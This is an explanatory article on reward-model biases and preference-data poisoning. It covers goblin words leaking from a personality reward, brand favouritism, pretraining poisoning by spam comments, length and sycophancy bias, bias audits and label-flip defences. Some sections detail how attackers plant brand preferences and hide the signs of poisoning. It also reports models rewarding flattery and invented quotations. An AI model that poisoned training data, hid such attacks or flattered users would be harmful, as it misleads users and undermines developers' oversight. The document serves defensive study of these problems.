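In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, newly launched in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed, in which staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

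This didn't look especially alarming, but the creatures became more common again after the launch of GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that they clustered in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

The cluster alone didn't show the cause, because the instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language and people who choose such a personality may talk about fantasy games more often. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2%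 of the datasets audited.

This is similar to measuring attribute preference, but less exact. The outputs differed in more than one word, so the ones with goblins may also have been more playful. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of the bonus or the method that produced the reward. Still, the explanation is plausible. The company wanted playfulness, "goblin" often appeared in playful outputs, and the reward didn't separate the two.

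The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but OpenAI found that use of the two words increased over training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. As an invented example, if training raises the rate from 1% to 5% in Nerdy answers, it might also raise it from 0.02% to 0.1% in other answers. RankPoison, which used "How" as its trigger, similarly made answers longer even for questions without that word.

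Developers can make the spread worse by reusing a model's outputs as training data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex's prompt. Removing a faulty reward evidently doesn't undo its effects on existing data and models.

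### Brands that the preference data hardly mention

Chatbots favour certain brands as well as harmless words like "goblin". In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. Most models said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they tended to choose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. The picks were mostly smaller or more specialised brands, such as Firefox instead of Chrome and Signal instead of WhatsApp.

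To find out where these favourites come from, Parikh examined three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy chose from a short list that included the brand that models usually name and the brand they usually pick. The table shows how strongly the copies favoured the usually picked brand over the usually named one, averaged over the 26 categories.

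| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52% | 76% | +24 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 58% | 69% | +11 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 57% | 73% | +16 |

Parikh did not test separate reward models, and no audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored brand names with one. But the probabilities of a model trained with DPO also imply a reward. The odds that Olmo 3 7B picks its usual brand roughly tripled during DPO, so the implied reward favours that brand by about 1.1 × β.

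Surprisingly, the preference pairs contain almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of Olmo 3's pairs for advice requests in the 26 categories. The usual pick appeared in three winning answers and one losing answer. By the simple count used for Lumo, so few pairs can't explain a shift across so many kinds of product.

A name can also get a bonus from pairs in which it doesn't appear, because names have associations. The simple count leaves this out. Associations are also why a bonus for Shell carried over to BP. If the winning answers tend to read like advice from a well-informed enthusiast, the model may come to favour brands that enthusiasts like. The effect also reached beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B favoured pesto 27% of the time after fine-tuning and 67% after DPO.

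Parikh suspects that the models picked up their preferences from the AI judges that decided which answers were better. GPT-4o had rated the answers for Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu 3's choices towards GPT-4o's preferences by 8 points, with a range of 2 to 14. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Parikh had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. The timing of the shift is also uncertain, because when Olmo 3 7B wrote its answers freely instead of having its probabilities measured, the shift came during reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

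In the survey, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. This preference obviously benefits Anthropic, but it may simply come from teaching a model what it is. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

### Love, freedom and the base model

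A reward model begins as a copy of a language model, so its preferences come from that model as well as from preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of the original model remains. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer, which produces a complete ranking without sampling.

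One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. In an earlier use of the method, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general by giving ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a psychologists' word list that separates "agency" (success, ability, freedom) from "communion" (love, family, friendship). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. Among the ten top-scoring words for the best thing, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words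 and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The original language models' probabilities for these words showed the same split before and after instruction tuning, so differences in the preference data can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. In the run they followed most closely, with 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first and then stopped changing about a third of the way through. Larger datasets reduced it further, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together. That is more than twice the size of the HH-RLHF portion that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned.

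Even training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, though, and may have preserved its values too.

These results fill a gap in the Lumo calculation. If no preference pair bears on an attribute, the data don't determine its bonus. In practice the reward model must start with some bonus, and little in training would change it. A rarely mentioned company could therefore keep whatever reputation it had in the original language model.

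That last step is an extrapolation, because the word lists cover broad values, not companies. One-word answers are also very different from normal conversation, and Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy to see whether it would inherit the difference.

### Planting a preference before the reward model exists

If reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, an attacker might plant one in the language model's training text without changing any preference pairs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* covers the poisoning of the language model, but not the transfer to a reward model. The planted texts were exchanges, under 40 words on average, that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers imagined an attacker who posts them as comments on ordinary websites.

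The researchers replaced existing comments in a public archive of web pages with the texts, rather than posting on real sites. They then ran the extraction and filtering tools that an open model's developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attacker a 0.13% chance per page of getting a comment through. For an attacker who targets only pages with comment sections, the chance is about 4%.

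The researchers also trained models of five sizes on poisoned text. They swapped the two names in test sentences to measure how often each model favoured the attacker's choice. Clean models favoured it 52–55% of the time before fine-tuning. The table shows the poisoned models' increase over that rate in percentage points, and the poison rate as a share of all training tokens.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after clean fine-tuning |
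|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the effect grew with model size, probably because the larger models trained on more text and therefore on more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on somewhat under 300,000 tokens of poison, and their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. As in the attacks on preference pairs, the amount of poison seems to have mattered more than its share of the training text.

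For the largest model, even the lowest rate means about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. If 4% of comments on suitable pages survive, the attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments, which is a lot of spam but feasible for an automated campaign.

The last column shows that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference, especially from the larger models. That makes the attack less promising, since many reward models start from fine-tuned models. The researchers didn't build a reward model, so the idea that the preference would reach one is an inference from Christian and colleagues' finding that differences between base models survive fine-tuning. A direct test would be to train a reward model from a poisoned language model on clean preference pairs, then repeat the name swap. This would take little compute at these model sizes.

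### From rewarding length to penalising it

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the reward that policies gained in RLHF. Length has been the standard example of reward model bias ever since. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it first among five style biases, on the grounds that reward models often score long answers highly regardless of how helpful they are.

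That description no longer fits every reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

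All five reward models failed this test. The oldest, a model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two answers were equally long, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models became less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and appear to have overcorrected.

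A different measurement can give the opposite result for the same reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the newer models, but its scores still rose with length across a benchmark of mixed questions, with a correlation of 0.27. Both results can be true. If tax questions get long answers that score highly and trivia questions get short answers that score poorly, scores will rise with length overall, even if the reward model prefers the shorter of any two answers to the same question. Only the preference between answers to the same question affects best-of-N, which never compares answers to different questions.

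Corrections for length can go wrong for the same reason. One method fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, then subtracts it from the scores. When *Reward Bias Substitution* applied it to general prompts, the overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation grew stronger in three of the four modern reward models, with shorter answers now scoring higher. On mathematics problems it grew stronger in all four, with longer answers scoring higher. A developer who checked only the overall correlation would miss the remaining length bias.

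Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models from inside. They averaged the internal representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and took the result as the direction in which the model encodes length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the representation of a new answer, the correction replaces h with

h − (p · h) × p

before the model computes its score. When the reward models ranked 64 answers to each general prompt, this reduced the average strength of the correlation with length from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on the benchmark of mixed questions fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

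### Flattery and users' votes

The same kind of correction failed for flattery. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The share of cases in which the models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user ranged from 24% for a Skywork model based on Qwen to 63% for the DeBERTa model. It was 58% for a recent Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI. Removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right.

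Users' votes can strengthen this bias, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later explained that the update combined several changes, including the reward from users' votes, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

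The votes therefore didn't have to become more biased for the model to become more sycophantic. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the votes put it 2 points ahead. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the votes 0.2, flattery loses by 0.4 points. At 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish the weights.)

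OpenAI's trial with real users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and a model trained to collect votes tends to score well on them. The checks OpenAI required before a release also didn't include a test for sycophancy. Early usage made the problem clear within two days of the full launch. The company changed the model's instructions that night and later restored the old version.

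### Searching for biases nobody has named

Length and flattery are easy to test for because researchers know to look for them. Some recent audits search for preferences nobody had thought of, either in the preference data or in the finished reward model.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues audited seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to represent the difference between the two answers in each pair with a few of 32 features. They then used a language model to put each feature into words, and a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

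In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices made by people in several countries, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues concluded from reading the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers where it matters, as an attacker hired by an oil company might want.

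The audit also supports the idea that SHP and HH-RLHF reward different tones, which may be why hostile answers did better on SHP. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The strongest preference in the Arena votes was against refusals. Refusing put an answer at a 31-point disadvantage, and the other answer was often unsafe.

That last preference came from a small number of labels. A reward model trained on the Arena votes chose the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then used the mathematics of a label-flipping attack to improve the model, flipping the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly. This raised the figure to 46.2%, and the model did about as well as before on everything else.

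Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in a finished reward model, the same Llama-based Skywork model that Fein and colleagues tested. A language model read high- and low-scoring answers and proposed features that might raise the score. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search kept features that raised the reward model's score but that a separate AI judge counted against an answer, then tried variations on them.

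They first tried the method on familiar features of style. The table shows the average change in score when an answer gained the feature.

| Feature | Mixed prompts | Requests for how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

A reward model's bias can depend heavily on the subject. The preference for lists was absent on average, but in how-to guides a list added 2.3 points to an answer's reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size gives an answer a 91% chance of being preferred over its rival.

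The search covered 20 subjects and found ten biases that held up on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, found by accident after a typing error in one answer led to a series of guesses about typography. A more worrying bias was that when a user asked about an event that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from an official. The researchers then tested subtly false details of all kinds, which raised the score by 2.5 points on average.

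These bonuses aren't much smaller than the 3.9 points that 1,000 injected pairs gave Lumo in the simple calculation. The scales of two reward models aren't strictly comparable, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a bonus of 2.5 gives an answer a 92% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer, so an ordinary bias can be nearly as decisive as a planted one.

Smaller audits have mostly found stylistic preferences. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model and identified six suspicious preferences, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for shortcuts in the answers in a reward model benchmark and found that length, formatting and the wording of refusals often indicated which answer the benchmark preferred.

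Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model ranks answers from the language model it was built on slightly higher than other reward models do. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between reward and how typical an answer was of a given model, about 0.1 on average but between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value for some models. A reward model built on a company's own language model could therefore give that company's chatbot a small advantage without anyone arranging it.

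None of these searches found a preference for a brand, but they weren't well suited to finding one. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested the first step of their method by adding artificial bonuses for three features of style. The step was most likely to identify the right feature when only some of the sampled answers had it, and did poorly with features that were very rare or nearly universal. It would probably miss a brand that appears in one answer out of a thousand.

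## Whether a planted preference can be told from an ordinary one

Suppose an audit does find that a reward model favours one brand. The developer can measure the preference, but will also want to know whether somebody planted it. There is a good argument that the reward model can't settle this:

1. Preferences have no ground truth, so nobody can prove that a single label is false.
2. Planted pairs look much like clean ones.
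3. Planted pairs hardly change clean accuracy.
4. Reward models that nobody has attacked show the same kinds of preference.

The conclusion holds in the strictest sense even without these premises, since identical labels produce the same reward model whether they come from an honest fan or a paid attacker. The premises are needed for the stronger claim that a developer can't tell which explanation is more likely.

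### How far the premises hold

A single label is weak evidence of a planted preference because honest annotators often disagree, but a large set of labels can be much stronger evidence. If annotators don't care about Lumo and the answers are otherwise equally good, the chance that the Lumo answer wins all 1,000 of 1,000 comparisons is one in 2^1000. People can also recognise doubtful labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, asked people to recheck 100 labels that a statistical method had flagged in HH-RLHF. They judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 out of 100 labels chosen at random.

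An attacker can avoid false labels by making every planted answer better than its rival. Every label is then correct, and the brand gets some of the credit for the answers' quality. Experiments by Hahm and colleagues show that honest judges can spread a bias in this way. Using better answers weakens the effect, because their quality explains part of their success. In the earlier example, this cut Lumo's bonus from 3.9 to 3.0.

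Baumgärtner and colleagues provide most of the evidence that planted pairs resemble clean ones. They found that planted answers were very similar to the original winners in meaning and wording, and concluded that anomaly detection or clustering wouldn't easily remove the poison. But they also found a larger difference in token use. On HH-RLHF, the divergence was 0.15 between original winners and losers but 0.27 between original winners and planted answers. On SHP, the figures were 0.11 and 0.32. The HH-RLHF attack also put the target's name into 2,500 answers, which a simple count of names might reveal.

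Individual poisoned pairs are much harder to detect. *The Alignment Illusion* tested detectors on the poisoned image pairs from its own attack. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector based on reward scores found 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. If an attacker poisoned 1,000 of 100,000 pairs, this detector would flag 86 poisoned pairs along with about 4,950 clean ones.

Clean accuracy tends to stay the same when the target attribute is rare. If 40 of the 43,835 HH-RLHF training pairs bear on the brand Lumo, only about two of the 2,354 test pairs will. Reversing both would change accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the sampling error of about two points either way for a test of this size. Similarly, the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* still improved on a helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark after DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Clean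 accuracy is therefore the wrong test, but comparing matched answers with and without the brand would reveal the preference immediately.

The claim about unattacked reward models is well supported for length, formatting and flattery. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that irrelevant demographic details in the prompt also affected a reward model's scores, and that reinforcement learning amplified the bias. Even a single word can strongly affect an unattacked model's scores. In the matched test by Hahm and colleagues, four public reward models scored the version *without* the word "AI" higher in 70–87% of comparisons, perhaps because the extra mentions read awkwardly.

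There is less evidence on brands, but chance alone could produce some strong preferences. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 brands, each relevant to ten comparisons, and annotators don't care about any of them. About 11 brands will win at least nine of their ten comparisons by chance. Nine wins and one loss give a brand a reward bonus of ln(9), or about 2.2, so an answer that names it has a 90% chance of beating an equally good answer that doesn't. Regularization would weaken these accidental preferences, but a developer who searched all 1,000 brands should expect to find a few.

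### Signs of an attack and how to hide them

Because the argument has gaps, circumstantial evidence can still be useful. Four signs would make it more likely that an attack occurred, though each has an innocent explanation and an attacker can weaken each one.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to weaken the sign | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference is unusually strong | Few clean pairs mention the name, so chance matters | Plant fewer pairs | A smaller bonus |
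| It applies to only one name | The original language model already favoured that name | Promote similar names too | Competitors benefit |
| It rewards praise but not criticism | Annotators dislike hostile answers | Leave out contrast pairs | Criticism earns a reward too |
| It comes from one data source | The source has unusual contributors or instructions | Spread the pairs over several sources | More accounts and more work |

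An attacker who weakens a planted preference to hide it can lose much of its effect on the policy. With 40 clean pairs split evenly, the attacker needs only 34 injected pairs to give Lumo a bonus of 1. The brand then wins 73% of comparisons instead of 98%, which looks much less suspicious. But at the optimum of the PPO objective with β = 1, the odds that the policy names Lumo grow only 2.7-fold, compared with 51-fold for the full attack.

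Leaving out contrast pairs removes one sign of poisoning but creates another. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left them out, their reward models preferred almost any mention of the target, even an insult, to the original winning answer. Honest annotators would rarely reward an insult to an unrelated product, such as a soft drink in an answer about wrinkles.

An attacker who spreads the poisoned pairs over several sources does more work but loses little of the effect. Even a preference concentrated in one source is weak evidence of poisoning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that annotators' labels shift systematically with their state while they work. If they do, a batch from one team could lean in one direction unintentionally.

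These signs are weaker evidence of an attack if they are also common without one. Suppose that one brand preference in 1,000 is planted, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of planted cases and 2% of ordinary ones. Finding that sign raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 3%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 47%, but only if the two were independent, which they often aren't. For example, a community of fans could produce a preference that is both strong and concentrated in one source. The 2% is an assumption, because no audit seems to have measured how often clean reward models strongly favour a brand.

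The developer must also suspect a particular attribute to look for these signs. Hahm and colleagues tried a method without this requirement. They drew 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether the answers' internal representations formed two clusters, one with high rewards and one with low. Their biased policy should produce such clusters, because it wrote good answers that mentioned AI and bad ones that didn't.

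The method flagged 50 prompts for the biased policy and two for an ordinary one. Only 44% of those 50 contained the phrase that triggered the bias, and the method missed 44% of the prompts that contained it. Still, the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger, "can you". The method could help with screening, but it depends on a gap in quality that an outside attacker's pairs don't have to create.

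### Length, opinions and brands

Length is the hardest target to attribute to an attack. An attacker can flip labels without adding any text, and clean reward models may favour either long or short answers. In the RankPoison experiments, the clean model leaned towards shorter answers and the poisoned one was almost neutral, so an auditor who expected neutrality would have suspected the clean model. RankPoison flips labels on pairs that a clean reward model scores as nearly equal, where an unexpected choice is easy to excuse. An annotator who always picks the longer of two similar answers might be an attacker, or might think that detail is helpful.

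A preference for an opinion of a named target is somewhat easier to attribute to poisoning. Many people sincerely hold strong views on refugees or Planned Parenthood, so biased annotators could plausibly explain the preference. That explanation is less plausible if the reward model favours the opinion in answers where it is irrelevant. The usual tone of the data also matters, because clean reward models favoured hostile answers much more on SHP than on HH-RLHF. A preference for hostility would therefore stand out more in a model trained on HH-RLHF.

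A narrow brand preference is the easiest to attribute to poisoning, because a brand has competitors to compare it with and an owner who would profit. An invented or newly launched brand would be especially clear, since neither the original language model nor ordinary annotators would know it. A preference for an old and popular brand is harder to attribute, because the brand may have earned its advantage.

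### Diagnosing a taste for one soft drink

Suppose a reward model seems to favour Tarn, an invented but long-established cola. The results for Tarn below are invented too.

The developer begins with pairs of answers that differ only in whether they suggest "a cold drink" or "a cold drink such as Tarn". The reward model scores the Tarn version higher 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a reward model trained on other data. The extra words therefore raise the score, but the name itself may not matter, because the reward model might favour any brand. The test also doesn't show where the preference came from. Separating the results by subject helps, because honest labels could easily teach a reward model to favour a named drink in advice on planning a party, but could hardly do so in advice on tax returns.

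Next, the developer replaces Tarn with a made-up cola, a piano brand and Pepsi in turn. If these names all win 88% of the time, the reward model probably scores brand names higher in general. If they all win about half the time, the preference is specific to Tarn. It could still come from what the original language model had learned about Tarn. The developer can check this by comparing the probabilities the language model gives each name in the same sentences.

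When Baumgärtner and colleagues promoted Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, replacing it with Pepsi lowered the reward model's preference only from 97% to 86%. A high score for Pepsi is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because a reward model that scores both drinks highly may still have been poisoned to promote only one.

The developer then reverses the sentiment toward Tarn. If praise for Tarn raises the score and criticism lowers it, the labels could come from sincere fans or from an attacker who used contrast pairs. If both raise the score, the reward model has learned to reward the name itself, which is harder to explain by labelers' sincere preferences.

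Even that pattern depends on the data. After the attacks that rewarded praise for Coca Cola, the reward models preferred criticism of the drink to the original winning response 26% of the time on HH-RLHF and 77% on SHP. Clean SHP models preferred critical mentions 67% of the time on average across the six targets, so much of the 77% may not come from the attack. Reversing the sentiment therefore shows more about what a reward model will encourage than about who caused the preference.

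Retraining without each data source in turn is the most informative test, but it also takes the most compute. Suppose the pairs come from five sources, one of which is a discussion forum. The preference for Tarn falls to 53% when the developer leaves out the forum, but stays between 86% and 89% when the developer leaves out any one of the others. If repeated runs give the same result, the forum's pairs are necessary for the preference. An attacker might have planted those pairs, or many of the forum's members might like Tarn.

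Sources may be poisoned even if removing any one of them has little effect. Suppose an attacker splits the 1,000 pairs from the Lumo example evenly between two sources. Removing either source leaves 500 planted pairs and lowers the bonus only from 3.9 to 3.3, which still gives the brand a 96% chance of winning. Training a separate reward model on each source could expose both.

To investigate further, the developer has to look at who supplied the pairs. Hundreds of Tarn recommendations from accounts created in the same week would be suspicious, and a message offering to pay for them would be close to proof. If the forum's members have discussed drinks for years and also recommend Tarn's competitors, their enthusiasm is more likely to be honest.

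### Removing a preference without explaining it

A developer who can't establish intent can still repair the reward model. OpenAI dropped the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins without needing anyone to blame.

One remedy is to add pairs that contradict the preference. *RewardExplainer* keeps the winning answer in a pair and has GPT-4o rewrite the losing one to include the unwanted feature, changing as little else as possible. This improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability to judge answers. In the Lumo example, 1,000 such pairs would bring the count to 1,020 wins and 1,020 losses, reducing the bonus to zero. The number actually needed would depend on how much worse the losing answers were in other ways, and too many pairs could create a bias against Lumo.

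*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the reward model's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method finds features that become unusually active when a rewording, a stock phrase or a planted trigger reverses the model's preference. It then suppresses those features during scoring, without changing the reward model's training. It treats ordinary shortcuts and planted triggers as the same kind of fault. A preference for Lumo on ordinary prompts has no trigger, so it would need a separate test.

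Another option is to change the policy's training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* uses pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant demographic detail, and compares the two answers under the same prompt. This made the policy's answers more consistent and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

All these remedies need to know which feature to correct. Hahm and colleagues tested three general methods that don't:

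- InfoRM trains the reward model to keep information that predicts the label and discard other information about the answer.
- WARM trains several reward models from the same starting point with different settings, then averages their parameters.
- RRM adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts, so that irrelevant features appear more evenly among winners and losers.

The reward models were trained on preference data in which good answers tended to mention AI. Before PPO, the policy mentioned AI in 19% of its answers. The win rate in the table is the policy's average result against its starting version, as judged by GPT-4.1, with ties counted as half a win.

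| Method | Reward model prefers the matched answer with "AI" | Highest share of answers with "AI" during PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

None of the methods removed the bias, and the two that limited it also limited the improvement in quality. An ordinary reward model preferred the matched answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time, and InfoRM and WARM made that preference stronger. Mentions of AI predicted the labels very well, so InfoRM would be expected to keep them. WARM averages models, which cancels mistakes that differ between them, but its models all learned from the same biased pairs. WARM might work better with models trained on separate data sources, because an attacker would then have to poison several of them.

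RRM addresses the imbalance in the data more directly. In the original pairs, when only one answer mentioned AI, it was almost always the winner. After RRM's additions, the winner alone mentioned AI in 10.3% of pairs and the loser alone in 4.1%. By the simple count, the best-fitting bonus falls from 5.8 to 0.9, which is consistent with RRM's weaker preference in the matched test.

Under best-of-N, bias and win rate rose together in almost the same way for all three methods. The lower bias of InfoRM and RRM under PPO may therefore come largely from slower learning overall.

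Hahm and colleagues also repeated the whole RLHF process. In each new round they took the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts, added the resulting pairs to the data and trained a new reward model. They then restarted PPO from the original policy. The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth.

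Five rounds of data collection and training took a lot of work and only partly remedied the bias. By the fifth round, both answers mentioned AI in 65% of the pairs, up from 3%. The reward model learns about quality from such pairs without the word being involved. But when only one answer mentioned AI, that answer still won more than 400 times as often as it lost, so the new data never contradicted the bias. The policy's quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

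Methods for correcting length bias work the same way whether or not somebody planted the preference, but it is hard to decide what the corrected reward model should prefer. If a developer had adjusted the clean model in the RankPoison experiment until it chose the longer answer in half of the test pairs, the result would have been close to what the attacker achieved. The clean model preferred short answers partly because short refusals were safe. A correction should therefore compare versions of the same answer with and without padding, and leave alone any length that carries useful content.

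### Training that tolerates flipped labels

Developers can also limit the harm a false label could do without identifying which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) developed two such methods for log-linear DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In this setting, a flipped label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, so the developer can calculate the size of the shift for every pair before training.

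Trim-K removes the K pairs whose labels could do the most harm, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. If the dataset has N pairs, the flips that survive trimming can shift the average gradient by at most

K × δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest possible shift from any remaining pair. The full bound also includes the error from discarding honest pairs.

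The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from SHP and flipped 30% of the labels, which the paper calls a severe stress test. The table gives the KL divergence between the policy from clean DPO and each method's policy, measured on sets of 100 possible answers to each prompt; lower is better. The penalty in some rows pulls the parameters towards their starting values.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target policy |
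|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the labels it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and discarded many unflipped ones. Adding the penalty helped much more, and trimming then gave a further improvement of 9%. The method designed for random mistakes was the best defence against them but the worst against the targeted attack, so success against noisy labels is a poor predictor of success against an attacker.

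The zeros in the first column assume that the developer knows there is no attack and sets K to zero. When the developer wrongly expected 48,000 flips in clean data, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In further tests on three datasets, trimming with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack, and most attacks that promote names or longer answers corrupt 5% of the data or less.

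The divergence could also be small for the kind of change an advertiser wants. If a policy named a brand in 1% of its answers instead of 0.1%, and nothing else changed, the brand would appear ten times as often, but the divergence would be only about 0.007. That is no larger than the harm from using Soft-Trim-K on clean data. The method's guarantee also does not cover injected pairs, which are the natural way to promote a brand that the data hardly mention.

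### Tracing a preference to its labels

Retraining without each source becomes impractical when the sources are hundreds of annotators. Influence functions offer an estimate instead. Min and colleagues used them to calculate how the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient on the trusted pairs) · H⁻¹ · (gradient on the training pair)

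H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means the training pair makes the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

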